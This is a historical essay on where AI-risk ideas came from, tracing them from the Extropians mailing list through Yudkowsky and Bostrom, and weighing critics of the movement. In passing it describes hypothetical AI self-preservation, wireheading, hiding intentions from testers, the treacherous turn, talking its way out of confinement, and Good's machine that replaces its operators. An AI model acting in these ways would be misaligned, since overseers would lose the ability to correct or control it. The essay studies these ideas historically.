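| Confining an AI | Hanson, 1998 | Vinge, 1993: confinement fails because a much faster mind would talk its way out |
| Hurrying AI to escape other dangers | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Moravec, 1988 |
| An AI that protects itself to reach its goals | den Otter, 2000 | Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 |

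The Extropians knew some of this work. Max More had put Moravec's book on his reading list, and Hanson built the 1998 discussion around Vinge. Den Otter still added something when he argued that any mind with goals must stay alive, because a novel can illustrate a danger without giving a reason to expect it. But the timeline rules out any version of the network account that credits the group with inventing the problem.

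Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993, three years before the surviving archive begins. He credited the Extropians list with many important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed, but he did not say which ideas or who proposed them. He thought the messages from before 1998 were private, but when a reader pointed out that the archive included 1996 and 1997, he said he had probably got the year wrong. When another reader complained that he had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for one from before 1993. The reader replied that nobody criticises an idea until it becomes popular, which is a good reason to expect any history of early warnings to look one-sided.

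Maxwell Tabarrok read the archive and wrote in *a double feature on the extropians* that he was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI the list had covered in 1996. He was right about the speed of a takeoff, which Hanson and Clemmensen argued over that autumn. But most of the surviving arguments about whether a superintelligence would be good date from December 1998 or later. Similar arguments also don't prove influence, because a researcher today can arrive at Billy Brown's worries about changing values without having heard of him.

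Jon Evans told the story as a family history in seven parts. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, titled "The Wunderkind", begins with Yudkowsky, "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list. Evans writes that effective altruism, the AI risk movement, some cults and Bitcoin grew from that "odd seed". Even this series about the group therefore opens with one person. The opening fits Bitcoin badly, since Finney, Szabo and Dai were interested in cryptography independently of Yudkowsky. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, a collected version with updates, gives the mailing list as the common origin, which is fairer to its other members.

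*The Future Is Extropian* (2025) makes a similar claim, describing the connection between Bitcoin, artificial general intelligence (AGI), prediction markets and the rationalist movement as "lineage not coincidence". Its author ran the list in 1996, was a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004, and worked at an AI company called a2i2 with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. His career is a useful first-hand link between the Extropians and the modern industry. But he presents his own philosophical project as the continuation of extropianism, which gives him a reason to exaggerate how much descends from it. Shared assumptions alone also do not establish a lineage, because people who hold them can invent similar things separately.

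### What scholars have added

Scholars have mostly studied transhumanism as a body of ideas, with AI as one part of it. Elise Bohan wrote a doctoral thesis on the history of transhumanism. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier used the Extropian archive, published books and the papers of an earlier futurist to compare what transhumanists wanted for the world as a whole.

Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier begin their account of transhumanism in Britain after the First World War with two socialist scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who hoped to abolish capitalism as well as redesign the human body. The movement's centre later moved to the United States, and its members turned to liberalism and computers. By the 1990s it had split again, with More wanting to do without states and Bostrom wanting them to cooperate against existential risks. Bostrom argued that humanity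 cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that kills everyone. He also thought that free markets would neglect such dangers, because preventing a distant catastrophe earns little money now.

This matters for judging the critics because it shows that fear of extinction changed Bostrom's politics. He kept the Extropians' belief in superhuman AI but gave up their faith that free individuals would handle it well. But Bell and Taillandier build their history around six prominent thinkers, with only More and Bostrom representing the whole period since the Cold War. That approach suits a history of political thought, but it cannot show who on the mailing list first worried about AI. They also describe the founders of the World Transhumanist Association as a group of Extropians, which is a poor description of David Pearce, one of those founders.

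Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied what the network became. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to a notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the reason for the work is that this community's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so people need to understand the culture to evaluate the claims. The study helps explain how a belief could spread from a web forum to a government office, but it does not test whether the belief is true.

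Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature instead. They searched two large journal indexes in September 2024, found 233 entries, and narrowed these to 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk. Almost none of the 81 discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Many treated the arrival of superhuman AI as an event with a calculable probability. The three researchers advise readers to ask who is speaking, and whether that person or their employer has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

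Their method excluded mailing lists and blogs, where the network did most of its arguing, and they cite other scholars for the movement's history. They also place the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen in the same longtermist movement as Bostrom. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented, so this grouping puts him with some of the people he most opposes.

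### The Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same history. In her draft chapter *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), she calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues this in six steps.

1. The Extropians were libertarians who celebrated technology, and by the late 1990s their reputation was a burden to anyone who wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously.
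2. Bostrom, Pearce and Hughes created more respectable organisations, and in 2002 Hughes advised the movement to stress safety and fairness.
3. Transhumanists began presenting their goals as charity. The Singularity Institute asked donors in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned to cure ageing, argued that this would add more healthy years to people's lives than feeding the starving.
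4. In 2003 Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste supplied a moral theory. It argued that people who want as many good lives as possible should make preventing extinction their first priority.
5. Effective altruism attracted people by talking about global poverty and then led the most committed towards AI and the far future.
6. Money for "safety" paid for the technologies that transhumanists had wanted from the beginning.

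Gleiberman calls the central tactic inoculation, in which admitting an idea's dangers in advance protects it from critics. On her account, transhumanists warned about superintelligent AI in a way that made its arrival seem certain and made them seem the right people to manage it.

Gleiberman has good evidence for who was involved and for much of the order of events. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman 2023), the peer-reviewed companion to the chapter, draws on 4,836 public texts, including 849 from the movement's main forum. She also used archived web pages to recover material that organisations had changed or deleted. The texts show that leading members talked about AI among themselves years before most newspaper readers connected it with the movement. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote approvingly that new members "tend to start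 off concerned about global poverty or animal suffering" and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk.

That sentence shows that MacAskill knew about the path and liked where it led, but not that he or anyone else had promoted charity for the poor as bait. Toby Ord's pledge to live on a modest allowance was a financial sacrifice, which suggests that his commitment to such charity was sincere. Gleiberman reasonably decided against interviewing members because she expected them to be less candid with her than in their own forums, but this left her to infer private motives from public writing. She also says that the movement's main thinkers were all "directly or peripherally" involved in transhumanism, but peripheral involvement is weak evidence of a common plan.

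The dates are also a problem for this account. Bostrom was warning about superintelligence more than three years before Hughes gave his advice. Gleiberman describes a turn from Yudkowsky's Friendly AI to "AI-safety", but by 2001 Yudkowsky was already using "Friendly" to mean an AI whose goals would remain good for people. The donor appeals she quotes date from the following year, so the institute was writing about friendliness while openly asking for money to create smarter-than-human AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one aim was a disguise for the other.

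Her account of Bostrom's paper leaves out how strongly its arithmetic favours caution. The paper says that delaying the settlement of space by one second costs more than 10²⁹ potential lives, which sounds like an argument for hurrying. But suppose, to take a round figure, that civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then cost

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1%

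of the total. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would cost the same on average. By this reasoning people should accept an enormous delay for a small gain in safety. A reader may find the whole calculation absurd, but it is a poor cover for someone who wants to build AI quickly.

Gleiberman makes a stronger case about funding. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and five years later OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a race between companies to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also supported the work of the roboticist Pieter Abbeel as AI safety, and Abbeel co-founded Covariant, whose robots do the work of people in warehouses. Gleiberman writes that such funding seems to speed up harm "even if inadvertently". If she is right, this is a serious criticism of the funders, but it does not support calling something a Trojan horse, which implies deliberate deception.

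They also have to keep it secret. Bostrom told a *Washington Post* reporter in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI killing everyone. Gleiberman quotes both men, and she is right that a newcomer who cared about malaria might not have known their views. But Soares later wrote a book with Yudkowsky against building superintelligence, and someone can sincerely want everyone to stop working on a technology now while still wanting it eventually.

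### TESCREAL and longtermism

Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, identified a larger group of related movements, which they called TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics.

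In their 2024 paper, they ask why so many companies are trying to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that much of the motivation comes from a set of values with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Globaia, which summarises the paper for general readers, adds that not everyone associated with the TESCREAL ideologies accepts all of their views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. On this reading, the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI and leaves open what any particular engineer believes.

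Transhumanism does have a link to eugenics. Haldane promoted a limited form of it, although Bell and Taillandier note that he attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify inequality between races and classes. Bostrom rejected central planning of births but wanted parents to be free to select their children's genes, with the state subsidising good choices and banning harmful ones. But fear of AI has other sources. Turing and Good could foresee machines taking control without any theory of human breeding. Gebru and Torres also need to show that ideology drives companies more than the hope of profit does, and tracing where the ideas came from cannot show this.

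In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk from April 2026, the philosopher Alice Crary concentrates on longtermism. She argues that it came before effective altruism, though longtermists usually present it as a late branch of that movement. Bostrom absorbed transhumanism on the Extropians list and published his paper on astronomical waste in 2003. Ord was working with him by 2006. Yudkowsky wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave the movement that name. Crary says that Ord and MacAskill's later books on longtermism omit transhumanism entirely.

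Crary is right about the order, but that doesn't establish cause. Peter Singer's 1972 argument about helping the distant poor predates all of it. Crary says that Ord "would have been aware" of the rationalist route to effective altruism because he used Yudkowsky's blog by 2009, but she is inferring what he read and what he made of it. She also dates Yudkowsky's two blogs to the early 2000s, although the first began in 2006.

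Crary's main complaint is that longtermism allows AI companies to treat their business as philanthropy and to play down the harm it already does. She refers her audience to *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker's attack on the futures that technology billionaires promise. She also has a moral objection, which doesn't depend on where longtermism came from. Longtermists add up everyone's well-being, so they may have to prefer a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable to a smaller one whose lives are good.

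### The reply in *Asterisk*

Ozy Brennan answered Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

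Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat premises that people share in an argument as a creed they all hold. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Torres fears that longtermists would sacrifice living people for an imagined paradise. Brennan replies that longtermists seldom act on their strangest thought experiments, and that their large funders also pay for work that helps people now. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

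Brennan deals almost entirely with Torres and so says little about Gebru's question of why companies want AGI. The essay ends by tracing Torres's criticism to "a complete rejection of technological progress". That description has some basis, since Torres has called for an end to technological innovation, but a person who rejects all new technology could still be right about longtermism.

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

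Philosophers call this mistake, judging whether a claim is true by its origin, the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable way to do chemistry, but he was right about the ring. Similarly, den Otter's selfishness does not refute his argument that an AI with goals would protect itself. The fallacy can also work in an idea's favour, when people believe a warning because a prodigy thought of it or because it came from Oxford.

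Only evidence about such a claim can support or refute it. In one of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would run into physical limits and falling returns to research. Hanson made a related objection to Clemmensen in 1996. Whether Thorstad and Hanson are right depends on how quickly chips, software and research improve, which can be studied without knowing anything about the Extropians.

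People from the same mailing list have also reached opposite conclusions about AI safety, so their Extropian past cannot count against both sides. Mindplex describes a recent debate between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the movement, More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Yudkowsky thought people must solve the safety problem completely before building advanced AI. The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and stressed the danger of not building advanced AI.

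Origin does matter to someone who cannot judge the arguments and has to rely on other people's opinions. In the earlier invented example, a person's estimate of the danger rises from 10% to 25% after a careful group gives a warning. If the person then learns that the group would have given the same warning whether or not it was true, the estimate should go back to 10%, but there is no reason to lower it to 1%. Discovering a bad origin removes the support that the group's opinion seemed to give, but it is not evidence that the group was wrong.

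For the same reason, agreement between old correspondents such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. A closed group can also miss objections that outsiders would have raised. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped the burdens of academic life but may have lost some of its strengths.

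Interests matter most in explaining which dangers receive attention. One real risk can draw money away from another because rich people find it more interesting. According to Crary, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Musk also owns an AI company, which is a reason to examine the institute's priorities closely but doesn't refute anything it publishes. The interests have also changed since the 1990s. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors who expect a profit have put about $268 million into safety companies. Those budgets reveal more about who shapes the agenda today than the Extropians' membership does.

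A term's history can also reveal a value judgement in it. When Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, he was writing as a transhumanist, and the potential he feared humanity might lose included becoming posthuman. A person can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing that staying human would be a catastrophe.

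## What did Yudkowsky and Bostrom contribute that the network did not?

Billy Brown and den Otter made good arguments about dangerous AI before 2001, but neither seems to have turned his emails into anything longer. The best reason to treat Yudkowsky and Bostrom as founders is that they wrote long texts about problems that others had raised only in passing. These texts included definitions and proposed solutions, and strangers could find, cite and criticize them. How much credit the two men deserve depends on what was new in the texts, which also contain opinions that neither is famous for.

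### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky came to see AI as dangerous in two stages over about four years. In March 2000 he still wanted AI soon, although he called its motives a coinflip. By November he had stopped assuming that a superintelligence would discover an objective morality and follow it. In April 2001 he sent the Extropians a draft on Friendly AI, which he said he was circulating "in the community first".

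Yudkowsky (2001) published the finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June, when he was 21. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes. But he also wrote that "fear of minds-in-general is unfounded", because the urge to abuse power was a product of human evolution. He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI, once built, should not "race at maximum speed" towards superintelligence and as much physical power as it could get. In his chapter on policy, he put a minus sign beside the headings for regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside "selective support".

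Three years later, Yudkowsky thought disaster was likely unless somebody first solved a very hard problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which he announced as *Collective Volition*, he called wiping out the human species the "easier problem". Someone only had to find a few methods that let an AI improve itself, without necessarily understanding why they worked. Faster computers would reduce the brilliance this required, but would not help with Friendly AI at all.

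His later memories agree fairly well with these texts. In his 2008 posts he wrote that he first had doubts in 2000 and realised in late 2002 that he was not ready to build an AI. The posts make the first doubt sound like the turning point, but the 2001 text shows how confident he remained after it. Even in 2004 he did not want everyone to stop. He hoped his own side would finish a safe superintelligence before anyone else carelessly built one.

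### Designing for mistakes

Brown had argued in 1999 that nobody could define "harm" and "human" well enough for a machine, and that a self-modifying AI might replace whatever it used to interpret its values. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky responded to this kind of worry by dividing the task of making an AI friendly into three problems. He called them content (getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly), acquisition (making it able to learn what is friendly) and structure (making it *want* to learn).

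Yudkowsky thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Acquisition was probably harder, but he thought anyone who could build an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved the general problem of learning. Most people argued about content, which he called the icing on the cake. An AI that wanted to learn, and could, would be able to correct its programmers' mistakes about content.

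Bostrom had already suggested in 1999 that an AI should want to interpret its values as its creators intended. Yudkowsky's contribution was to treat this as a design problem and ask what could go wrong with each part. He argued that a designer should prepare for AI to improve suddenly, even though a forecaster may reasonably doubt that it will. He compared the task to building a toll bridge, where a careful accountant assumes that half as many cars as expected will cross, but a careful engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them fifteen-ton trucks.

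| Question | Easier assumption | What a cautious designer should assume |
|---|---|---|
| How long does an AI take to go far beyond humans? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Can people switch off a faulty first version? | Yes | No, so it must contain no fatal error |
| Can people see what it is thinking? | Yes | No, and it could probably hide bad intentions |
| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

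The third row matters for the history because Yudkowsky, in his surviving 1998 reply to Hanson's plan for testing AIs, does not mention that an AI might deceive its testers.

Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about safeguards. In March 2000 he had decided against letting programmers override his planned Sysop, but *Creating Friendly AI* includes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI counts the improvements it makes to itself while unsupervised. After 50,000, it stops pursuing growth for its own sake and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it puts itself into stasis until they arrive. This works only if the AI accepts the rule, so the safeguard depends on the structure problem, which Yudkowsky had not solved.

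### What should a Friendly AI do?

In the 2004 essay Yudkowsky asked what a Friendly AI should aim for. He imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", then act where those wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need much more agreement to steer the world towards one particular future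 than to prevent a particular disaster. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

Others had suggested parts of Yudkowsky's basic idea earlier. In 1982, I. J. Good suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. Bostrom came closer in a 2003 paper, which said people could ask a superintelligence how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and greater intelligence. The online copy is slightly revised, so the exact wording may be later. Yudkowsky added the rules for combining many people's wishes and for deciding when the AI should do nothing.

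He also admitted that he could describe the step from a reading of Fred's brain to Fred's volition only as "something complicated", and that calling a program a volition-extrapolator would not make it one. He warned that arguing about goals was fun and distracting when nobody knew how to give an AI any goal reliably. The essay is therefore better evidence that he had described the problem well than that he was close to solving it.

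### What was new in Bostrom's papers?

Bostrom was thinking about an AI's motives before his December 1998 argument with Yudkowsky. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), he proposed a discipline called the philosophy of superintelligence and put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50%. His questions included whether people could program a superintelligence in advance to be good, whether it could outwit them despite strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. The surviving text is his second revision, dated 19 September 1998, so he had raised these questions by then, and possibly as early as April 1997.

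In one example, Bostrom imagined an AI that can rewire itself however it likes and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. It will realise that it can switch on the pleasure directly and ignore the physics. Bostrom concluded that such an AI needs a goal outside itself, such as the solution to the problem, because feeling pleased would not achieve that. He called his arguments "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary", but his account of why rewards may fail is clearer than anything in the surviving list messages from before 1999.

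The next paper was less original. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, tried to estimate when computers would match the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷. Moravec had got a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, by comparing the human retina with computer programs that did similar work. Bostrom used the two numbers as upper and lower limits and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower one between 2004 and 2008. In October 2005 he added a note that an IBM machine had passed it. He had never said that hardware alone would be enough, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

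The paper also predicts that people would build superintelligent machines if they could guarantee the machines would never harm humans, and would probably build them even without that guarantee. Bostrom thought a ban would fail because profit, curiosity, ideology and the military value of AI were too strong as motives.

Bostrom thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg, among others, for comments on this paper, and thanked them again in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. In that shorter article, Bostrom (2000) wrote that AIs would probably improve quickly beyond the human level, but that each further improvement might be harder to make. Hanson had been telling the Extropians this since 1996. The journal *Futures* later published the article with replies from other writers, so the subject had some academic readers before FHI opened.

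Some of the definitions also appeared in the network first. In August 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians in *FAQ* that a superintelligence was any intellect that greatly outperformed the best human brains in practically every field. He used almost the same words in his 2003 paper.

### Existential risk, and the case for hurrying

Bostrom's most original early contribution was the category of existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss the owner can recover from, and genocide destroys one people. An existential risk threatens all of humanity and allows no recovery. He divided existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never becomes posthuman), shrieks (a posthuman world that achieves only a small part of what was possible) and whimpers (a slow loss of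 everything people value).

Much of what Bostrom put into these categories came from other people. Drexler had written about dangerous nanotechnology, and den Otter had worried about one selfish uploaded person taking over, which Bostrom listed as a shriek. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth of the eleven bangs, which he ranked roughly by probability. His example was an AI that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. He cited the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. Yudkowsky used almost the same example in the finished version, attributing it to an imaginary sceptic.

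Bostrom's new contribution was to consider these dangers together and ask what followed. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%. His rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. Because bans would probably not stop everyone, he also wanted people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nobody on the list seems to have set out a comparable framework.

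Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that people would probably have to take the gamble of building it sooner or later, and that a successful superintelligence could protect them from nanotechnology and other dangers. He concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible". Moravec and Yudkowsky had both made this argument earlier.

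To see how the argument works, suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and nanotechnology has a 10% chance (the figures are invented). If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.

Hurrying therefore looks better, but only if waiting does nothing to make superintelligence safer. If the extra years let researchers reduce its risk to 5%, the total for nanotechnology first becomes

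1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5%,

and hurrying is a mistake. Bostrom had accepted this point in 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that a delay could be right. In 2003 he apparently did not expect the extra time to help that much.

The same paper contains the famous paperclip example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories. At the January 2026 debate among veterans of the movement, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have thought of it first. The argument doesn't depend on paperclips, and Yudkowsky and den Otter had already discussed a shoe-making AI in March 2000.

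Bostrom also repeated his 1999 argument that an AI would not want to change its goals. He added that the argument applied only to a mind with a clear top goal, which humans may not have. He claimed only that a friendly AI would not deliberately stop being friendly, so his argument did not rule out the accidental change that Brown feared.

### *Superintelligence*

Most of the main arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already appeared elsewhere. He brought these arguments together, named several of them and separated them from the transhumanist politics around them. The philosopher John Danaher explained three of Bostrom's disaster scenarios in a piece for IEET, the think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded. In perverse instantiation, an AI achieves a harmless-sounding goal in a way its makers would hate. In infrastructure profusion, it turns everything within reach into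 equipment for pursuing its goal. In mind crime, it creates conscious minds inside a computer and mistreats them.

The dangers Bostrom named all have earlier versions. Muehlhauser traced perverse instantiation to Jack Williamson's 1947 story about overprotective machines. The calculator that consumed the solar system is an example of infrastructure profusion. Yudkowsky worried about what Bostrom called mind crime in 2001, when he wrote of somebody creating "a tormentable AI on their home computer". In 2003 he described to Hibbard the danger Bostrom later called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel.

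Putting the arguments in one place was still a contribution. A newcomer in 2000 would have had to follow den Otter's and Brown's emails across several threads, while a reader of Bostrom's book in 2014 could follow one continuous argument and say where it failed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called the book a "dense meditation" and noted that it had nevertheless become a *New York Times* best-seller. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the academic journal *Futures*, which had published Bostrom's article on the same subject more than a decade earlier.

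### The same background, different conclusions

Most Extropians did not follow Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Max More was not among the first to warn about AI, which suggests that belonging to the group was not enough to make someone fear it. Some transhumanists also thought Bostrom had abandoned their outlook. The sociologist Steve Fuller, also writing for IEET, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat rather than a possible opportunity. Fuller thought a disaster that killed many people but not everyone was much more likely than extinction.

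The disagreement was still going on when More, Natasha Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026. According to Mindplex, More said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it.

Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known one another for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." Mindplex's writer, who is firmly in favour of AI, took this to mean that people should learn to live with some disagreement between humans and machines. Sandberg's view is harder to establish, because Mindplex attributes only the claim about paperclips to him. It credits the case for several layers of imperfect safeguards to "other participants" without naming them.

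Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project because nobody can see how current systems reach their decisions. In 2001 he had told designers to plan for this problem, so his later pessimism comes partly from losing confidence that anyone could do so.

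### Warnings from outside

The warning also predates the network. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were "creating our own successors". He thought machines would develop as animals had, becoming more powerful and more able to control themselves until humans became the inferior race. Butler wrote about machines in general and did not explain how one might come to have a goal.

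Turing's 1951 lecture was closer to the modern argument. He thought once machines began to think, they would soon leave human powers behind, and that people should expect them "to take control". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained in 1959 how an intelligence explosion might make this happen. He thought the explosion could lead to a utopia or to human extermination, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

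In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might not be enough. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the machine recommends well-paid, older operators who aren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. Good therefore wanted people to pay close attention to a machine's motivation, and proposed an association to study the subject. He stated the core of the warning almost thirty years before Bostrom proposed his new discipline.

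Vernor Vinge belonged partly to the network, since the Extropians built their 1998 discussion around him, but his 1993 warning did not depend on them. To show why confining a superhuman AI would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners.

Bostrom's interest in extinction owed a lot to the philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) covered several of the disasters on Bostrom's later list. Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which Bostrom explained with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. If someone draws number 7 from one of the urns, that draw is 100,000 times more likely from the small urn, so the ball almost certainly came from there. Leslie applied the same reasoning to birth order. A person alive today is about the sixty billionth human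 to be born, and that position is more likely if humanity ends fairly soon than if trillions of people are still to come. Bostrom later argued that applying this reasoning to the real world was a mistake, but he thanked Leslie for comments on the existential risk paper.

Other outsiders warned about AI at the same time as the Extropians. The British engineer Kevin Warwick warned in *March of the Machines* (1997) that robots might exterminate people. Bostrom was selective about which warnings he adopted. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly equal ability was extremely unlikely.

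### Ideas, institutions and persistence

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was the first to think that AI might be dangerous. Yudkowsky's best claim to originality is that he made safety a design problem in which programmers will certainly make mistakes and the AI has to want to correct their mistakes. Bostrom's best claim is the concept of existential risk and the framework he built around it. His arguments about AI itself were often clearer than earlier ones, but fewer were new.

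Yudkowsky and Bostrom both have a strong claim to have built institutions, although neither did it alone. Yudkowsky needed Brian and Sabine Atkins for his institute, and LessWrong grew out of a blog that FHI had helped to start. Bostrom needed James Martin's money and the support of people at Oxford, but he was the one who proposed an institute on such an unusual subject.

Yudkowsky probably stands out most for his persistence. He has written about superhuman AI since 1996 and has tried to make it safe since about 2000. Bostrom has written about it since at least 1998, but spent much of FHI's first four years on human enhancement. Wei Dai, Goertzel and Sandberg also stayed with the subject for decades. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had the advantage of salaries, which funders paid because the two had persuaded them that the work mattered.

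### What would have happened without them?

Nobody can know what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Bostrom would probably still have warned about superintelligence, since he was asking the main questions by September 1998. But his papers would have had less substance, because in 2003 he cited Yudkowsky both for the goal of friendliness and for experiments suggesting that a confined AI might talk its way out. Brian Atkins might have funded another project, perhaps one that simply tried to build AI. Technical work on safety would probably have started later, when progress in machine learning gave researchers their own reasons to worry.

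Without Bostrom, Yudkowsky would still have had an institute and a mailing list. He might have taken longer to give up his faith in objective morality, although Brown and den Otter were arguing with him too. Academic interest would probably have suffered more. James Martin would very likely have given Oxford his money anyway, but the university might have used FHI's share for something unrelated to extinction. Probably no one else in the network could have written *Superintelligence* for a university press in 2014. Hanson had the academic standing but doubted the sudden takeoff, and Sandberg came to Oxford because Bostrom hired him.

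If neither man had taken up the subject, somebody else would probably have repeated the warning, as people had done several times since 1951. But such warnings had not produced a lasting research field in the more than forty years between Turing's lecture and Vinge's article, and Good's 1970 call for an association apparently had no result. Advances in machine learning in the 2010s would have made the subject harder to ignore. Without the two men, the field therefore seems more likely to have been delayed, perhaps by five or ten years, than never to have formed, though this guess could easily be wrong in either direction.
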